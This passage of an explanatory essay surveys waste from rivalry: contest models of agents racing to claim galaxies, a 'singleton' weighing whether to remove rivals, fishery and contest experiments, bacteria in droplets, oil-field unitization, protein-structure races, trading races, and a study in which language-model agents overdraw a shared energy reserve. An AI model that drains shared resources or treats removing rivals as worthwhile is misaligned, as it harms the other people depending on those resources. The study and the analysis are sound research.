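galaxies. It should burn more until the last bit burned gains it no more than it costs, which happens when c_B/(c_A + c_B)² = 1. Since the agents are identical, both burn the same amount c, so 1/(4c) = 1 and c is 0.25.

Each agent burns half of its holdings and gets half of the second galaxy, which leaves it with 0.75 of a galaxy. If both had burned only a token amount, they would still have split the second galaxy equally and ended up with almost 1 each. Together they burn a quarter of the two galaxies, although neither is impatient.

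The result depends heavily on how effectively burning more resources increases an agent's share. The exponent m measures this in the contest formula used for races, and each agent burns m/4 of a galaxy. The calculation above uses m = 1.

| m | Share of its holdings each agent burns | What each agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 galaxies |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.975 |
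| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.9975 |

At m = 0.1, each agent burns a twentieth of its holdings. An agent that burned twice as much as its rival would then get only about 52% of the second galaxy, compared with 67% at m = 1.

The loss also depends on how much is still unclaimed. Suppose the same two agents compete for 100 galaxies at once. Even at m = 0.1, each would like to burn 2.5 galaxies, but it owns only half a galaxy, so it burns all of it. Each then gets 50 galaxies. The race has consumed everything they started with, but that is less than 1% of the total.

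If the 100 galaxies are contested one after another, the agents can use what they won in earlier contests to compete in later ones. They then burn about half as much as they win at m = 1, and about a twentieth as much at m = 0.1. An expansion in many short steps therefore gives rivals more to burn than one in a few long steps, though they have nothing left to compete for after the last galaxy.

Estimates of the damage from rivalry therefore depend on how much more territory an agent gets by spending more once its probes are near the speed limit. Nobody has established how much that is. If each probe has an equal and independent chance of arriving first, an agent's chance of winning a star is its share of the probes sent there, which is the case m = 1.

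In that case, because each of the probes described earlier uses up only about one part in 200 billion billion of the mass of a star like the Sun, adding another is worthwhile even if it hardly improves the odds. Each side would keep adding probes until it had sent about 50 billion billion to a single star, using up mass equal to a quarter of the star's.

With so many probes, the chances would probably no longer be independent. Probes launched together would meet much of the same gas and dust, so whatever delayed one would often delay the others. The agents would also have to turn huge amounts of matter into energy before the race was over. If they could use only starlight, then in the 100,000 years light takes to cross our galaxy, they could use at most about a hundred-thousandth of the light that stars like the Sun emit in their lifetimes.

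Fighting could raise m again. If two sides reached a star together and the one with more warships took it, extra ships would be useful even if they were no faster. Sandberg's assumption that claimed resources are safe rules out battles over settled stars, but not a fight between two fleets that reach an empty star together.

Speed alone therefore seems unlikely to burn much of the universe. The case for large losses is stronger for numbers and weapons, but it needs both a high m and a quick way to release the energy of stars. If either is missing, removing the rivals would save very little.

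### Rivals that start far away

An agent that has defeated every rival on Earth might still have to compete with alien civilizations. It may not know whether they exist, and it can't remove them before it arrives.

Suppose alien civilizations surround us, the nearest are D light-years away, and we both start expanding at the same time at nearly the speed of light. Each side then gets the space up to the halfway point. If we leave a year late, the border moves half a light-year toward us, and we lose about 3/D of our territory.

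| Distance to the nearest aliens | Share of territory lost by waiting a year | Wait worth accepting to cut the risk of total failure by one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| None close enough to meet | 1 in 5 billion | 5,000 years |
| 1 billion light-years | 1 in 330 million | 330 years |
| 1 million light-years | 1 in 330,000 | 4 months |
| 1,000 light-years | 1 in 330 | 3 hours |

Distant aliens give a singleton only a weak reason to hurry. If they are a billion light-years away, a singleton that delays loses about 15 times as much to them as to the expansion of the universe, but waiting a thousand years would still lose it only about three parts in a million of the resources it could reach. Aliens a thousand light-years away would be a much stronger reason to hurry.

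Our own existence is some evidence against close neighbors. If fast-expanding civilizations were common, one would probably have taken our part of the universe before we evolved. Sandberg notes that any civilization can reason this way, though the argument is weaker for slow expanders.

Aliens can affect where an agent goes as well as when. If civilizations appear at a known rate, Sandberg recommends concentrating on distances near the typical spacing between them. Closer resources are probably unclaimed but fewer, and someone else will probably have taken those farther out. If the rate is unknown, the agent should spread its effort over a wide range of distances. If the two sides would meet only beyond the edge of the reachable region, the agent need not worry about another civilization getting to resources first. When both start at the same time and travel equally fast, this means the other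 civilization is more than about 30 billion light-years away.

Extra speed is worth less to an agent with distant rivals than to an agent alone. Suppose an alien civilization is advancing toward us at 99% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe during the trip, going at 99.9% instead of 99% would move the border outward and gain us about 1.4% more volume. A lone agent would gain about 2.8%, because nobody would be coming the other way. Against rivals from the same solar system, a small difference in speed can decide who gets every star, because both sides approach the same stars from the same direction.

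A lone agent may also create rivals by expanding. Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce coordination over large distances, so settlement could still cause major waste if the settlers have bad ground rules, or none, when they lose contact. A colony a billion light-years away would wait at least two billion years for an answer from home. If its goals change in that time, it becomes a rival to the original agent.

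## Laboratory experiments with people and microbes

The models so far assume that a sole owner finds the pace that best suits its goals. Real owners may misjudge that pace, which could explain some of the overuse that people blame on rivals. Experimenters can test this by giving one person sole use of a resource.

### A fishery to yourself

Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, asked 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, to manage a simulated fish stock. Each person had exclusive rights to their own copy of the stock, which started out unfished. On average, they still built 60% more fishing capacity than was optimal and reduced the stock to 15% below its optimal level.

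Moxnes thinks they probably misperceived feedback, meaning how their own decisions would affect them later. An invented example shows how an unfished stock could mislead a manager. Suppose a stock of x tons grows by 0.4x(1 − x/100) tons a year, and each boat catches 1% of the stock a year. Twenty boats catch about 20 tons in the first year, when the stock starts at its unfished level of 100 tons. They eventually bring the stock down to 50 tons and catch 10 tons a year, the most it can supply indefinitely. A manager who thinks the first year's catch is normal will buy more boats, and will still own them when the catch falls.

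With 60% more boats, all of them fishing, the stock in this example would fall to 20 tons. For the stock to be only 15% below its best level, about nine of the 32 boats would have to stay in port. The yearly catch would then be 9.8 tons instead of 10, so nearly all the loss would come from buying unneeded boats. Moxnes's participants did set tough quotas, as governments have in Norway and elsewhere, so they may have lost more on boats than on fish.

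No rival caused these losses, so they aren't waste in the sense used for the deposit. They are closer to what Omohundro called a vulnerability, and driving off competitors would not prevent them. Suppose a shared stock is 35% below its best level, and a lone manager would keep it 15% below. Removing the rivals then recovers only 20 of the 35 points, so blaming rivalry for the whole shortfall would overstate the benefit of removing it.

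Everyone in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show how much difference rivals would have made. People who had spent years competing for fish may also have carried that habit into the experiment.

Moxnes (1996), in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, also had people set reindeer quotas in a district where earlier overgrazing had severely depleted the lichen that the animals eat, and everyone erred toward overuse. Moxnes attributes this to static thinking, meaning that people overlooked how the lichen changes over time. For example, if the lichen grows by 10 units a year and the herd eats 14, cutting the herd until it eats 11 may feel tough, but the lichen keeps shrinking.

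The experiment had 48 participants, some of whom received exact figures on how fast the lichen regrows at each level. Nobody behaved optimally in the first two years. Over the next two, ten of the participants with the figures brought their quotas within the range of the best policy, compared with one of those without. This suggests misjudgment rather than impatience, because learning the regrowth rates would not make someone more patient. Moxnes (2000), a later article with the same main title as the fishery study, drew lessons from four laboratory experiments on renewable resources.

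### Paying too much to win

When people have rivals, they usually spend more than contest theory predicts. In a typical experiment, each participant receives some money and can spend part of it in Tullock's contest with m = 1, where a participant's chance of winning equals their share of total spending.

Sheremeta (2013) reviewed such experiments and found median overspending of 72% across the sample. The table applies this figure to a prize of 100.

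| Contestants | Total spending in theory | Total if everyone spends 72% more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 86 |
| 3 | 67 | 115 |
| 4 | 75 | 129 |
| 10 | 90 | 155 |

With three or more contestants, the group would spend more than the prize is worth and lose money on average. The rate of overspending isn't the same for every group size, though. Earlier analyses of pooled data from 30 contests, which Chowdhury and Marini (2024) revisited in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, found that overspending rises with the number of contestants, so the table may understate the losses of large groups.

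The theory is better at predicting how people respond to changes. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that most of these predictions hold up, including those about larger prizes, the number of contestants and the discouragement of weaker players. The theory is therefore more reliable for predicting whether removing a rival will reduce spending than for predicting how much people will spend.

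Some of the overspending may be error. Sheremeta's doctoral thesis, *Essays on experimental investigation of lottery contests*, found that people given more money tended to overspend, while those given less tended to underspend. Random mistakes could produce this pattern. In a contest among four people for a prize of 100, each should spend about 19. Someone who picks a number at random will spend 50 on average if given 100, but only 10 if given 20.

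In *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests*, Sheremeta (2010) found that many participants would pay to win a prize worth nothing. Anyone who only wanted money should have paid nothing, and errors don't easily explain why so many people paid. Sheremeta concluded that people value winning itself, although some may have been bored or felt that they were supposed to play.

Tullock's formula can include a taste for winning. If winning feels as good as receiving another w units, each of two contestants should spend (V + w)/4 when the prize is V. To explain all of the 72% overspending, w would have to be 72 for a prize of 100. With the same w, each contestant should spend 18 even when the prize is zero.

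The 2010 experiment also compared a single contest with an elimination tournament. In theory, total spending should be the same in both. If four people compete for a prize of 100 in a single contest, they should spend 75 in total. In a tournament, the two finalists should spend 25 each, so reaching the final is worth 25, which is half the prize minus the 25 spent. Each person should therefore spend 6.25 in the first round, which again brings the total to 75. Sheremeta's participants spent more in the tournament than in the single contest, so facing fewer opponents at a time did not reduce their spending.

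They also overspent in both rounds. With experience, they overspent less in the first round but not in the final. If practice corrects mistakes but doesn't change what people enjoy, this suggests enjoyment of winning mattered more in the final. Sheremeta's survey lists other possible causes, including misjudged probabilities and concern about how much the other players earn.

Making people unsure whether they have rivals is the closest thing to removing the rivals. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2017) found that participants overspend significantly less when they don't know how many others are in the contest and have a real chance of being alone.

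People overspend both when they enjoy winning and when they misjudge the fish stock, but removing rivals reduces only the first kind of overspending. A lone fishery manager still buys too many boats, while a lone contestant can take the prize with a token payment. Removing one of two contestants who enjoy winning therefore saves about 86 units, compared with 50 if they didn't enjoy it. However, the remaining contestant loses the pleasure of winning and might look for another opponent.

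### Fast and slow ways to use sugar

Microbes also face a choice between speed and efficiency. They break down sugar to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work. Yeast can get 32 units of ATP from each unit of glucose by respiration but only 2 by fermentation, according to *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior*. Fermentation uses glucose faster and supports faster growth. Many yeasts and bacteria rely on it or a similar process when sugar is plentiful, even if they have enough oxygen to respire.

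Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer explained this in 2001 as a problem of shared resources. *Experimental evolution and the adjustment of metabolic strategies in lactic acid bacteria* (Bachmann, Molenaar and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the argument. A population that respires can grow larger on the same sugar, but cells that ferment take sugar their slower neighbors would have used. The fermenting cells therefore multiply faster and take over, even though the population ends up smaller.

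*Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* (2015) gives a physical reason for the trade-off. Free energy that a cell stores in ATP can no longer drive the reaction that released it, so if the cell stored all of it, nothing would be left to keep the reaction going. The same link between speed and lost free energy applied to Omohundro's machines. The argument is strongest for single reactions near equilibrium, whereas a living cell runs a large network of reactions and uses ATP to make new cells with varying efficiency.

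Protein may also contribute to the trade-off, because respiration needs more of it than fermentation, and a cell that uses its protein to produce energy efficiently has less left for growth. Bachmann and colleagues favor this kind of explanation. But they also describe an experiment on *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used in cheesemaking, in which growth rates changed fourfold while protein levels hardly changed. Limited space in the cell membrane for proteins that take in sugar might explain the trade-off there.

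### Bacteria in droplets

If cells ferment because they share their sugar, giving each cell its own supply should favor the slow, efficient ones. Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues tested this in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies* (2013), using several closely related strains of *L. lactis*. They put single cells into tiny droplets of nutrient solution surrounded by oil, so that each cell and its descendants had a droplet's sugar to themselves. After the cells had grown, they merged the droplets, mixed the cells and used some of them to start new droplets.

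An invented example shows why this favors efficiency. Suppose a droplet holds enough sugar to produce 20 fast cells or 30 slow ones, and the researchers wait until both kinds have finished growing. The ratio of slow cells to fast ones then rises by 50% every round, so a slow mutant that starts as one cell in a million becomes as common as the fast cells after about 34 rounds. Now suppose both kinds share a flask with plenty of sugar, and the fast cells divide 20% more often. While the fast cells multiply a hundredfold, the slow ones multiply only 46-fold, so the ratio of fast cells to slow ones roughly doubles each round.

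In the experiment, selection in the droplets favored bacteria that grew more slowly but had a higher yield. Their metabolism had shifted from a pathway that makes two units of ATP per unit of glucose to one that makes three. Mutations had slowed the cells' glucose uptake, so they got more out of the sugar they took in.

The researchers then put a slow mutant back into shared cultures. Within 90 generations, its descendants had become fast and inefficient again through another mutation, which increased glucose uptake. This reversal makes it more likely that sharing the sugar caused the difference, rather than some other feature of growing in droplets.

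*Public goods and metabolic strategies* (Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2016) explains that a droplet usually holds no more than 100 cells, so a fast mutant is unlikely to arise there and take the others' sugar. Efficient mutants still arise somewhere in the population because there are millions of droplets.

In this experiment, slow lineages of bacteria replaced fast ones over many generations, much as fast lineages take over Hanson's frontier. Individual bacteria did not detect that they were alone and slow down in response. A person who gained exclusive rights to a fishery, by contrast, could change plans the same day.

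The droplets stopped the lineages from competing for sugar, but the lineages still competed for places in the next set of droplets, and those with more offspring got more places. If the researchers had carried forward equal numbers from every droplet, the slow cells would not have gained on the fast ones. The experiment therefore shows what happens when selection rewards yield instead of speed, but it doesn't show that an inherited habit of hurrying will fade once the rivals are gone.

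### When fast growth wastes little

The same method gave a different result with another species, *E. coli*. When glucose is plentiful, this species turns part of it into acetate, which biologists often describe as wasteful. In *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues (2021) grew *E. coli* in droplets for 53 rounds, expecting this to favor cells that turned less glucose into acetate. They examined 90 colonies and found no such cells.

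One evolved strain that was studied closely produced 9 to 13% more biomass than its ancestor, depending on the measure, yet it also grew 39% faster on glucose. Its cells were 11% smaller and 23% more numerous, and it made about as much acetate as before. After another 25 rounds in droplets, all 15 tested strains still produced acetate.

The difference seems to arise because *E. coli* can eat its acetate once the glucose has run out, whereas *L. lactis* can't use its own by-products in this way. A lone *E. coli* cell in a droplet therefore loses less by growing fast, because its descendants can later eat most of what it left. Similarly, the agent at the deposit would lose less by digging quickly if it could collect the spilled energy afterwards. The cells also shrink while they live on acetate, so the same amount of material makes more of them.

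Rabbers and colleagues built a model in which cells do best by turning some of their glucose into acetate first. It measures success as

ln(final number of cells/initial number)/time taken

which rewards speed, although the droplets gave every cell time to finish. The model is therefore a better guide to bacteria that live through cycles of plenty and starvation than to the experiment itself.

Part of the improvement came from a mutation that repaired a known defect in how the ancestor made some of the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The repair let the cells become both faster and more efficient. A cell has to give up speed for yield only when it is already close to the best combination its chemistry allows.

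Yeast may have had similar room to improve. In one droplet experiment, five of six yeast lines evolved a higher yield, and the gain was not associated with slower growth. Govindaraju (2025) also reports that yeast mutants from droplets had higher yields, in both biomass and number of cells. However, *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes* reports that droplets favored slower-growing species in cultures from stool samples, probably because these species no longer had to share nutrients with faster-growing ones.

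## What happened in the field when rivalry was reduced

Most of the field evidence comes from reforms such as giving each fishing boat its own share of the catch. These reforms leave the rivals in place and remove only what they gain by being first. That is a smaller change than removing the rivals, as the droplets did by giving each cell its own sugar. The closest field case to a sole owner is an oil field that several companies hand over to a single operator.

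### Individual quotas for fish

In the early 1990s, boats fishing for Pacific halibut off Alaska caught most of their fish in two or three openings a year, each about 24 hours long. The government limited the total catch and kept shortening the season because the fleet kept reaching the limit sooner. Crews went out whatever the weather. In 1995 the government divided the limit into individual quotas, and the season grew to about eight months.

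A hypothetical fleet shows why the season had become so short. Suppose 100 boats share a limit of 3,000 tons and each catches 10 tons a day. The season lasts three days and each boat lands 30 tons. If one owner replaces their boat with one that catches 20 tons a day, it lands about 59 tons. If every owner does the same, each boat lands 30 tons again, but the season lasts only a day and a half and the owners have paid for 100 bigger boats. If each boat instead has a quota of 30 tons, a bigger boat doesn't let its owner land more fish.

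The fleet catches 3,000 tons in every version of the example, so this race wastes boats and fuel, whereas the fish war depleted the stock. Critics complain that individual quotas do nothing to protect stocks, according to NOAA Sea Grant, a US government research program. They are right in the example, because the limit on the total catch protects the stock with or without individual quotas.

Economists call these quotas catch shares. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith compared US fisheries that had adopted them with others that had not in *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (2017). Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers economists say catch shares work* (2017) puts the number of fisheries at 39. They included halibut, Atlantic cod and Gulf of Mexico red snapper, but not fisheries without monthly catch records, such as Alaskan crab.

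The comparison group matters because seasons also change for other reasons. Suppose crews took 80% of the year's catch in the first month before a reform and 40% after it. If that share fell from 80% to 70% over the same years in a similar fishery without the reform, the reform accounts for a drop of 30 percentage points, not 40. Using such comparisons, Birkenbach and colleagues found that catch shares slowed the race to fish and lengthened the season.

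But many managers adopted catch shares because stocks were declining and seasons were shrinking, and a fishery at its worst may recover somewhat whatever its managers do. Comparing it with a fishery that was never in such trouble can't correct for this.

The number of boats may change too. Where owners can sell their quotas, some sell and leave, and critics say corporations end up with the quotas of small-scale fishermen. In the invented fleet, removing half the boats would double the length of the season even if the rest raced as hard as before. But a smaller fleet can't explain much of the change in halibut. To stretch the season from three days to eight months without anyone slowing down, the fleet would have had to shrink to about an eightieth of its size.

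Fishing did not always slow down. In fisheries with several species, crews sometimes caught the minor species faster to leave more time for fishing the valuable ones carefully. These crews had limited time even without the race, and ending the race changed how they used it.

A longer season doesn't prove that a fleet spends less, either, because a sole owner might also spread the catch over the year just to sell it fresh. *Slowing the race to fish*, by the same three economists, lists excessive investment in vessels among the costs of racing, but the season comparison measures timing, not investment.

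### Why neighbors drill too many oil wells

Under the American "rule of capture", oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. Oil also flows underground toward any well that lowers the pressure nearby. Companies with neighboring land therefore share one pool and drill extra wells to pump it faster.

Extracting oil too fast also leaves some of it behind. Gas dissolved in the oil helps push it to the surface, much as gas pushes soda out of a shaken bottle. If the pressure falls too quickly, the gas escapes first, and the remaining oil thickens and gets stuck in the rock. Companies then have to install pumps to get oil that would have flowed up by itself.

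*Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) describes two neighboring oil fields in West Texas in the late 1920s. Companies agreed to limit output on the Yates field within two months of its discovery, but they pumped almost without limits on the Hendrick field until the state intervened in May 1928.

| | Yates | Hendrick |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with wells, September 1927 | 6 | 18 |
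| Cost of drilling a well | $15,000 | $57,000 |
| Storage tanks, early 1928 | 0.8 million barrels | 11 million barrels |
| Cost of the tanks | $0.3 million | $3.8 million |

Yates was the larger field and eventually produced more oil, but Hendrick had 14 times as much storage because its companies pumped oil before they could sell it. They also drilled one well for every 10 acres, although one for every 80 would have drained the field quickly. Seven of every eight wells were therefore unnecessary, and these extra wells cost about $400,000 per 80 acres.

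Wells were cheaper on Yates, which should have encouraged more drilling, so the difference in cost doesn't explain the restraint there. But ownership also differed between the fields. One company had 12 of the first 17 wells on Yates and would have suffered most of the damage from a race. Its dominance made the agreement easier to reach, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the agreement from the effect of having one dominant company.

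The same pattern appeared across the five large fields that Libecap and Wiggins studied. Companies reached private agreements when ownership was about as concentrated as with five or fewer equal-sized companies. With the equivalent of about 10, they needed the state to enforce limits. On the East Texas field, which had more than 1,000 companies by early 1933, even the state failed to enforce them, and the governor twice closed the field under martial law.

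### Limits that rewarded drilling

Where regulators limited output, they often divided the total among wells. This slowed pumping but started a race to drill. In September 1931 the state allowed each well in East Texas to produce 225 barrels a day. Companies then drilled about 110 wells a week. To hold down total output, the state kept cutting the allowance, which fell to 37 barrels by December 1932.

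Texas law also guaranteed 40 barrels a day to wells that needed pumps. Companies therefore put $3,500 pumps on wells that flowed without them. A congressional committee later reported that the rules had contributed to 23,000 unnecessary wells, which cost $26,000 each, or about $600 million in total. Engineers testified that 3,000 wells could have drained the whole field.

Companies in the Yates field had been dividing output by acreage, which gave none of them a reason to drill more wells. When the state took over and based half of each company's allowance on its wells, the companies quickly drilled 51 new ones at a cost of $750,000. Each company could once again take a larger share by spending more, even though the number of rivals had not changed.

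Limits on output made oil fields last longer. In a comparison of 20 fields in four southern states, the ten discovered before regulation produced 8.6% of their peak output after 15 years, and the ten discovered later produced 73.9%. These figures exaggerate the benefit, because a limit also lowers the peak. A field that falls from 100 barrels a day to 74 under a limit may be no richer than one that falls from 860 to 74 without one.

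### One operator for the whole field

Under unitization, the companies on an oil field choose one of themselves to run the whole field, and they divide the profits by a fixed formula. The operator no longer gains by draining oil from a neighbor, because both share the income from every barrel. The owners and their need for money stay the same, so unitization comes close to removing rivalry without changing how patient the owners are.

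*The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) cites a trade journal's 1957 estimate that fully unitized fields recovered 44% of their oil and partly unitized ones 39%. Another estimate was that early unitization of fields that depend on dissolved gas would recover two to five times as much oil as unrestrained production.

When companies divide an oil field into several jointly run units rather than one, they still compete along the borders between units. Companies on the Slaughter field in West Texas formed 28 units, then drilled 427 water-injection wells along the boundaries to keep oil from crossing between them. Those wells cost about $156 million and weren't needed for production.

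Despite such gains, unitization spread unevenly. By 1975, single units covering whole fields produced only 20% of the oil in Texas and 38% in Oklahoma, compared with 82% in Wyoming. Texas required every company to agree to a unit, whereas Oklahoma could compel the rest to join once the holders of 63% of the acreage had agreed. Most of Wyoming's oil land belonged to the federal government, which encouraged companies to form a unit before they drilled.

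The timing mattered because nobody yet knew who had the best land. Once a company has found a rich spot, it may refuse any formula that doesn't reward it, and the others can't reliably check its claims. On the Prentice field, companies' estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100%, which helped delay their agreement for nine years.

Private agreements therefore usually come late, when the field is nearly empty and there is less to argue about. Comparing unitized fields with others often means comparing old fields with young ones. Balthrop and Schnier (2016), in *A regression discontinuity approach*, partly avoided this problem by studying wells near the border between Texas and Oklahoma, where the rock is much the same on both sides but the rules differ.

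In this comparison, Oklahoma wells produced oil more slowly at first but more in total. An early estimate put their lifetime output 150% above the Texas wells'. Unitization may not explain all of that difference. Even if it made a field yield five times as much, the statewide unitization shares from 1975 would account for a difference of no more than about 40%. Either the states' unitization shares differed far more near the border than statewide, or other differences between the states also mattered.

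Libecap and Smith (2001), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, show that when a field contains both oil and gas, separate owners may do better than they would under any single operator. One owner may want to sell the gas now while another wants to leave it in the ground to push up the oil, and there may be no joint plan that leaves both better off.

### Scientists who fear being second

Structural biologists work out a protein's three-dimensional shape by growing crystals of it, recording how the crystals scatter X-rays and fitting a model to the results. Spending more time usually produces a better model, but the team that publishes first gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures, to test whether teams hurry when they expect competition.

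They first estimated how attractive each protein was by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure. They based the predictions on facts available before anyone had solved the structure, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers mentioned it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely than those at the 10th to have two teams working on them at the same time.

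Hill and Stein measured time from the day a team X-rayed its crystal to the day it uploaded the structure. This omits the months spent growing crystals, which can be the longest part. They combined three measures of quality: how detailed the X-ray data were, how well the model fitted data the team had set aside as a test, and how many of the model's bond angles were implausible. The archive calculates or checks these figures itself, so teams can't inflate them.

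Adjusting for protein size, which predicts difficulty well, reduced the gap in quality by only about a tenth, so the gap probably isn't mainly due to attractive proteins being harder to solve. As a second check, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task is to solve many different proteins. Only 19% of their structures had an accompanying paper, compared with 83% for other labs, so these groups had less to lose by coming second.

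The table shows how work on attractive proteins differed from work on unattractive ones within each group, using the study's estimates without the size adjustment. Quality is measured in standard deviations, which describe how much structures typically vary.

| | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labs | 2.4 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
| Structural-genomics groups | 1.8 months longer | 0.3 lower |

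The ordinary labs rushed the proteins that mattered most, while the other groups took longer over them. The other groups' quality still fell a little on these proteins. This may be because they also cared somewhat about being first, in which case competition could account for the full 0.7 drop in quality in ordinary labs. But if these proteins are harder in ways that size doesn't capture, competition accounts for only about 0.4. Hill and Stein prefer the lower figure.

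The structural-genomics groups faced less competition than the ordinary labs but took less time on average, 0.6 years per structure compared with 1.7. This was largely because they seldom wrote a paper, so the averages alone could wrongly suggest that less competition makes labs hurry more. An agent that cares less about winning may similarly skip work that only helps it win, so it can be faster overall and still hurry less when a rival appears.

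Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that a rival was very unlikely expected to need 17 months, compared with 11 months for those told that one was very likely. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six checks. Hill and Stein assigned the scenarios at random, so difficult proteins can't explain the result. But only about a tenth of those invited answered, and people may not do what they predict. In a larger survey across other sciences, the expected time fell in every field when a rival was likely.

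Rushing wastes more time when the next team can't build on the first team's work. In an example from the paper, a biologist could spend a year on a good structure but spends six months on a rough one. Another team then has to grow new crystals and spend a full year to produce the good one. Together, the two teams spend 18 months on work that one team could have done in 12.

Hill and Stein estimate that such repetition has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 per structure. The lower figure covers about 19,000 repeated structures that clearly improved on the first, and the higher one covers all 55,000 repeats. Not all of this money was necessarily wasted. Some labs would have repeated the work anyway, perhaps with better equipment. A rough structure can be enough to show what a protein does, but it is often too rough for designing drugs, and the average wait for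 a better version was about three years.

One remedy they consider is to reserve a protein for the first team that successfully starts on it, so that the team can finish without competition. In their model, the team then takes as long as is best for science. Teams would still have a reason to race to start, much as Haddock's farmers raced to settle land, but that race would do less harm if the careful work comes afterwards.

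### Trading programs and millionths of a second

When a share's price rises on one exchange, offers to sell it on other exchanges are briefly out of date. A fast trading program can buy at the old price before the seller's program withdraws the offer. All the programs receive the same news, so the profit goes to whichever reacts first, in a race too quick for anyone to watch.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange concerning 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including the attempts that failed. They could therefore see who had raced and lost, whereas ordinary market records show only the winner.

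Among the 100 largest companies, each stock had about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the next program by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of all trading in these stocks. Six firms won 82% of the races.

The same study estimates that the sums add up to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. This figure is the prize firms compete for, not what they spend on cables, microwave links and programmers to win it. In Tullock's contest with m = 1, six equal firms would together spend 83% of the prize. Real firms might spend more or less, since they aren't equal and a tiny lead in speed can decide a race.

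Frequent batch auctions would remove most of the reward for speed. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval and then process them together, instead of handling them one at a time. If the interval is a tenth of a second, a program that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rival gains only when the interval ends between their two orders, which is a one in 10,000 chance. Otherwise the programs have to compete by offering a better price.

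Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. Firms that post offers now charge a little extra to cover what they lose to faster programs, and without the races they wouldn't need to. The figure is a prediction about a reform, from a model applied to 2015 data, so it is weaker evidence than the change in the halibut season. Programs have become faster since 2015, but that doesn't necessarily mean the races cost investors more.

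Similar contests happen on blockchains, which are shared records of transactions maintained by many computers. On many blockchains, a program can offer a higher fee to have its transaction handled earlier. When several bots notice the same profitable trade, they outbid one another, and the fee goes to whoever assembles the next batch of transactions. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, much of this bidding began to move into private auctions in 2021, partly so that losing bids would stop taking up space in the public record.

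In such an auction, as when Haddock's farmers bid for land, the money goes to a seller instead of being used up. But the bots may be worse off. If six bots race for a trade worth 100 by buying faster equipment, and spend the same share of the prize as the six equal trading firms, they keep 17 in total. In an auction, the winner pays almost 100, so the bots keep almost nothing. They may therefore prefer the wasteful race, as many small companies in East Texas did when they fought pumping limits in court.

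## Experiments with AI agents

Researchers can run the same AI agent many times and change one condition at a time, which isn't possible with a fishing fleet. Most experiments so far put agents in groups, others test an agent alone, and very few do both.

### Four copies and one reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four copies of a language model each run a household. Each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of spare energy by day and needs 10 kWh at night, including 3 kWh for things it can switch off. If it stores its spare energy in its own battery, it is normally 2.75 kWh short each night. It can request the rest from a reserve shared by all four households. If the reserve can't supply enough, the household has to buy the remainder from the grid at a high price.

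The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts with 30. When it contains S, it gains

rS(1 − S/60)

each day, so it refills fastest when half full. Heavy use also slowly reduces its capacity.

The researchers varied r and kept the households the same. The four households together needed 11 kWh a night from the reserve. Depending on r, this was 80%, 100%, 110% or 120% of the most the reserve could regain in a day. Even at 120%, the households could keep the reserve going indefinitely by cutting their combined use by about 2 kWh a night, or about half a kWh each.

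The researchers told each agent to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. They also told the agents that heavy use would reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone, but did not ask them to protect it. The agents could not talk to one another or see what the others had taken, and they did not know that the run would last 24 rounds. Each of three models did ten runs in each of six conditions, for a total of 180 runs.

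The table shows the reserve's average shortfall below half full, as a fraction of that level. A value of 0 means the reserve never fell below half full, and 1 would mean it was empty throughout.

| Demand relative to peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 110% | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 120% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
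| 120%, with faster renewal and higher demand | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The reserve lasted as long as demand did not exceed peak renewal, but all three models overdrew it when demand was higher. When demand was 120% of peak renewal and renewal was slow, 29 of the 30 runs ended with the reserve nearly empty. More than 93% of the expensive grid energy came in the second half of the run, so overdrawing mostly hurt the same agents later on.

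In the last row, the reserve refilled faster and demand rose in proportion. The models did even worse, so slow renewal did not cause their poor results.

### What patient rivals would have done

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rivalry could explain the depletion by calculating what two kinds of ideal decision-maker would do with the same reserve. The first is a single planner who runs all four households, much like a sole owner. The second is a group of four agents who each care only about their own household. They call the second case "open access", although no newcomers can join.

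At a discount factor of 0.95 per round, both the planner and the four self-interested agents preserve the reserve in every condition. At 0.90, the planner still preserves it, apart from a tiny shortfall when renewal is fast, but the self-interested agents drain it whenever demand exceeds peak renewal. When renewal is slow, they stop draining it once the factor reaches about 0.94.

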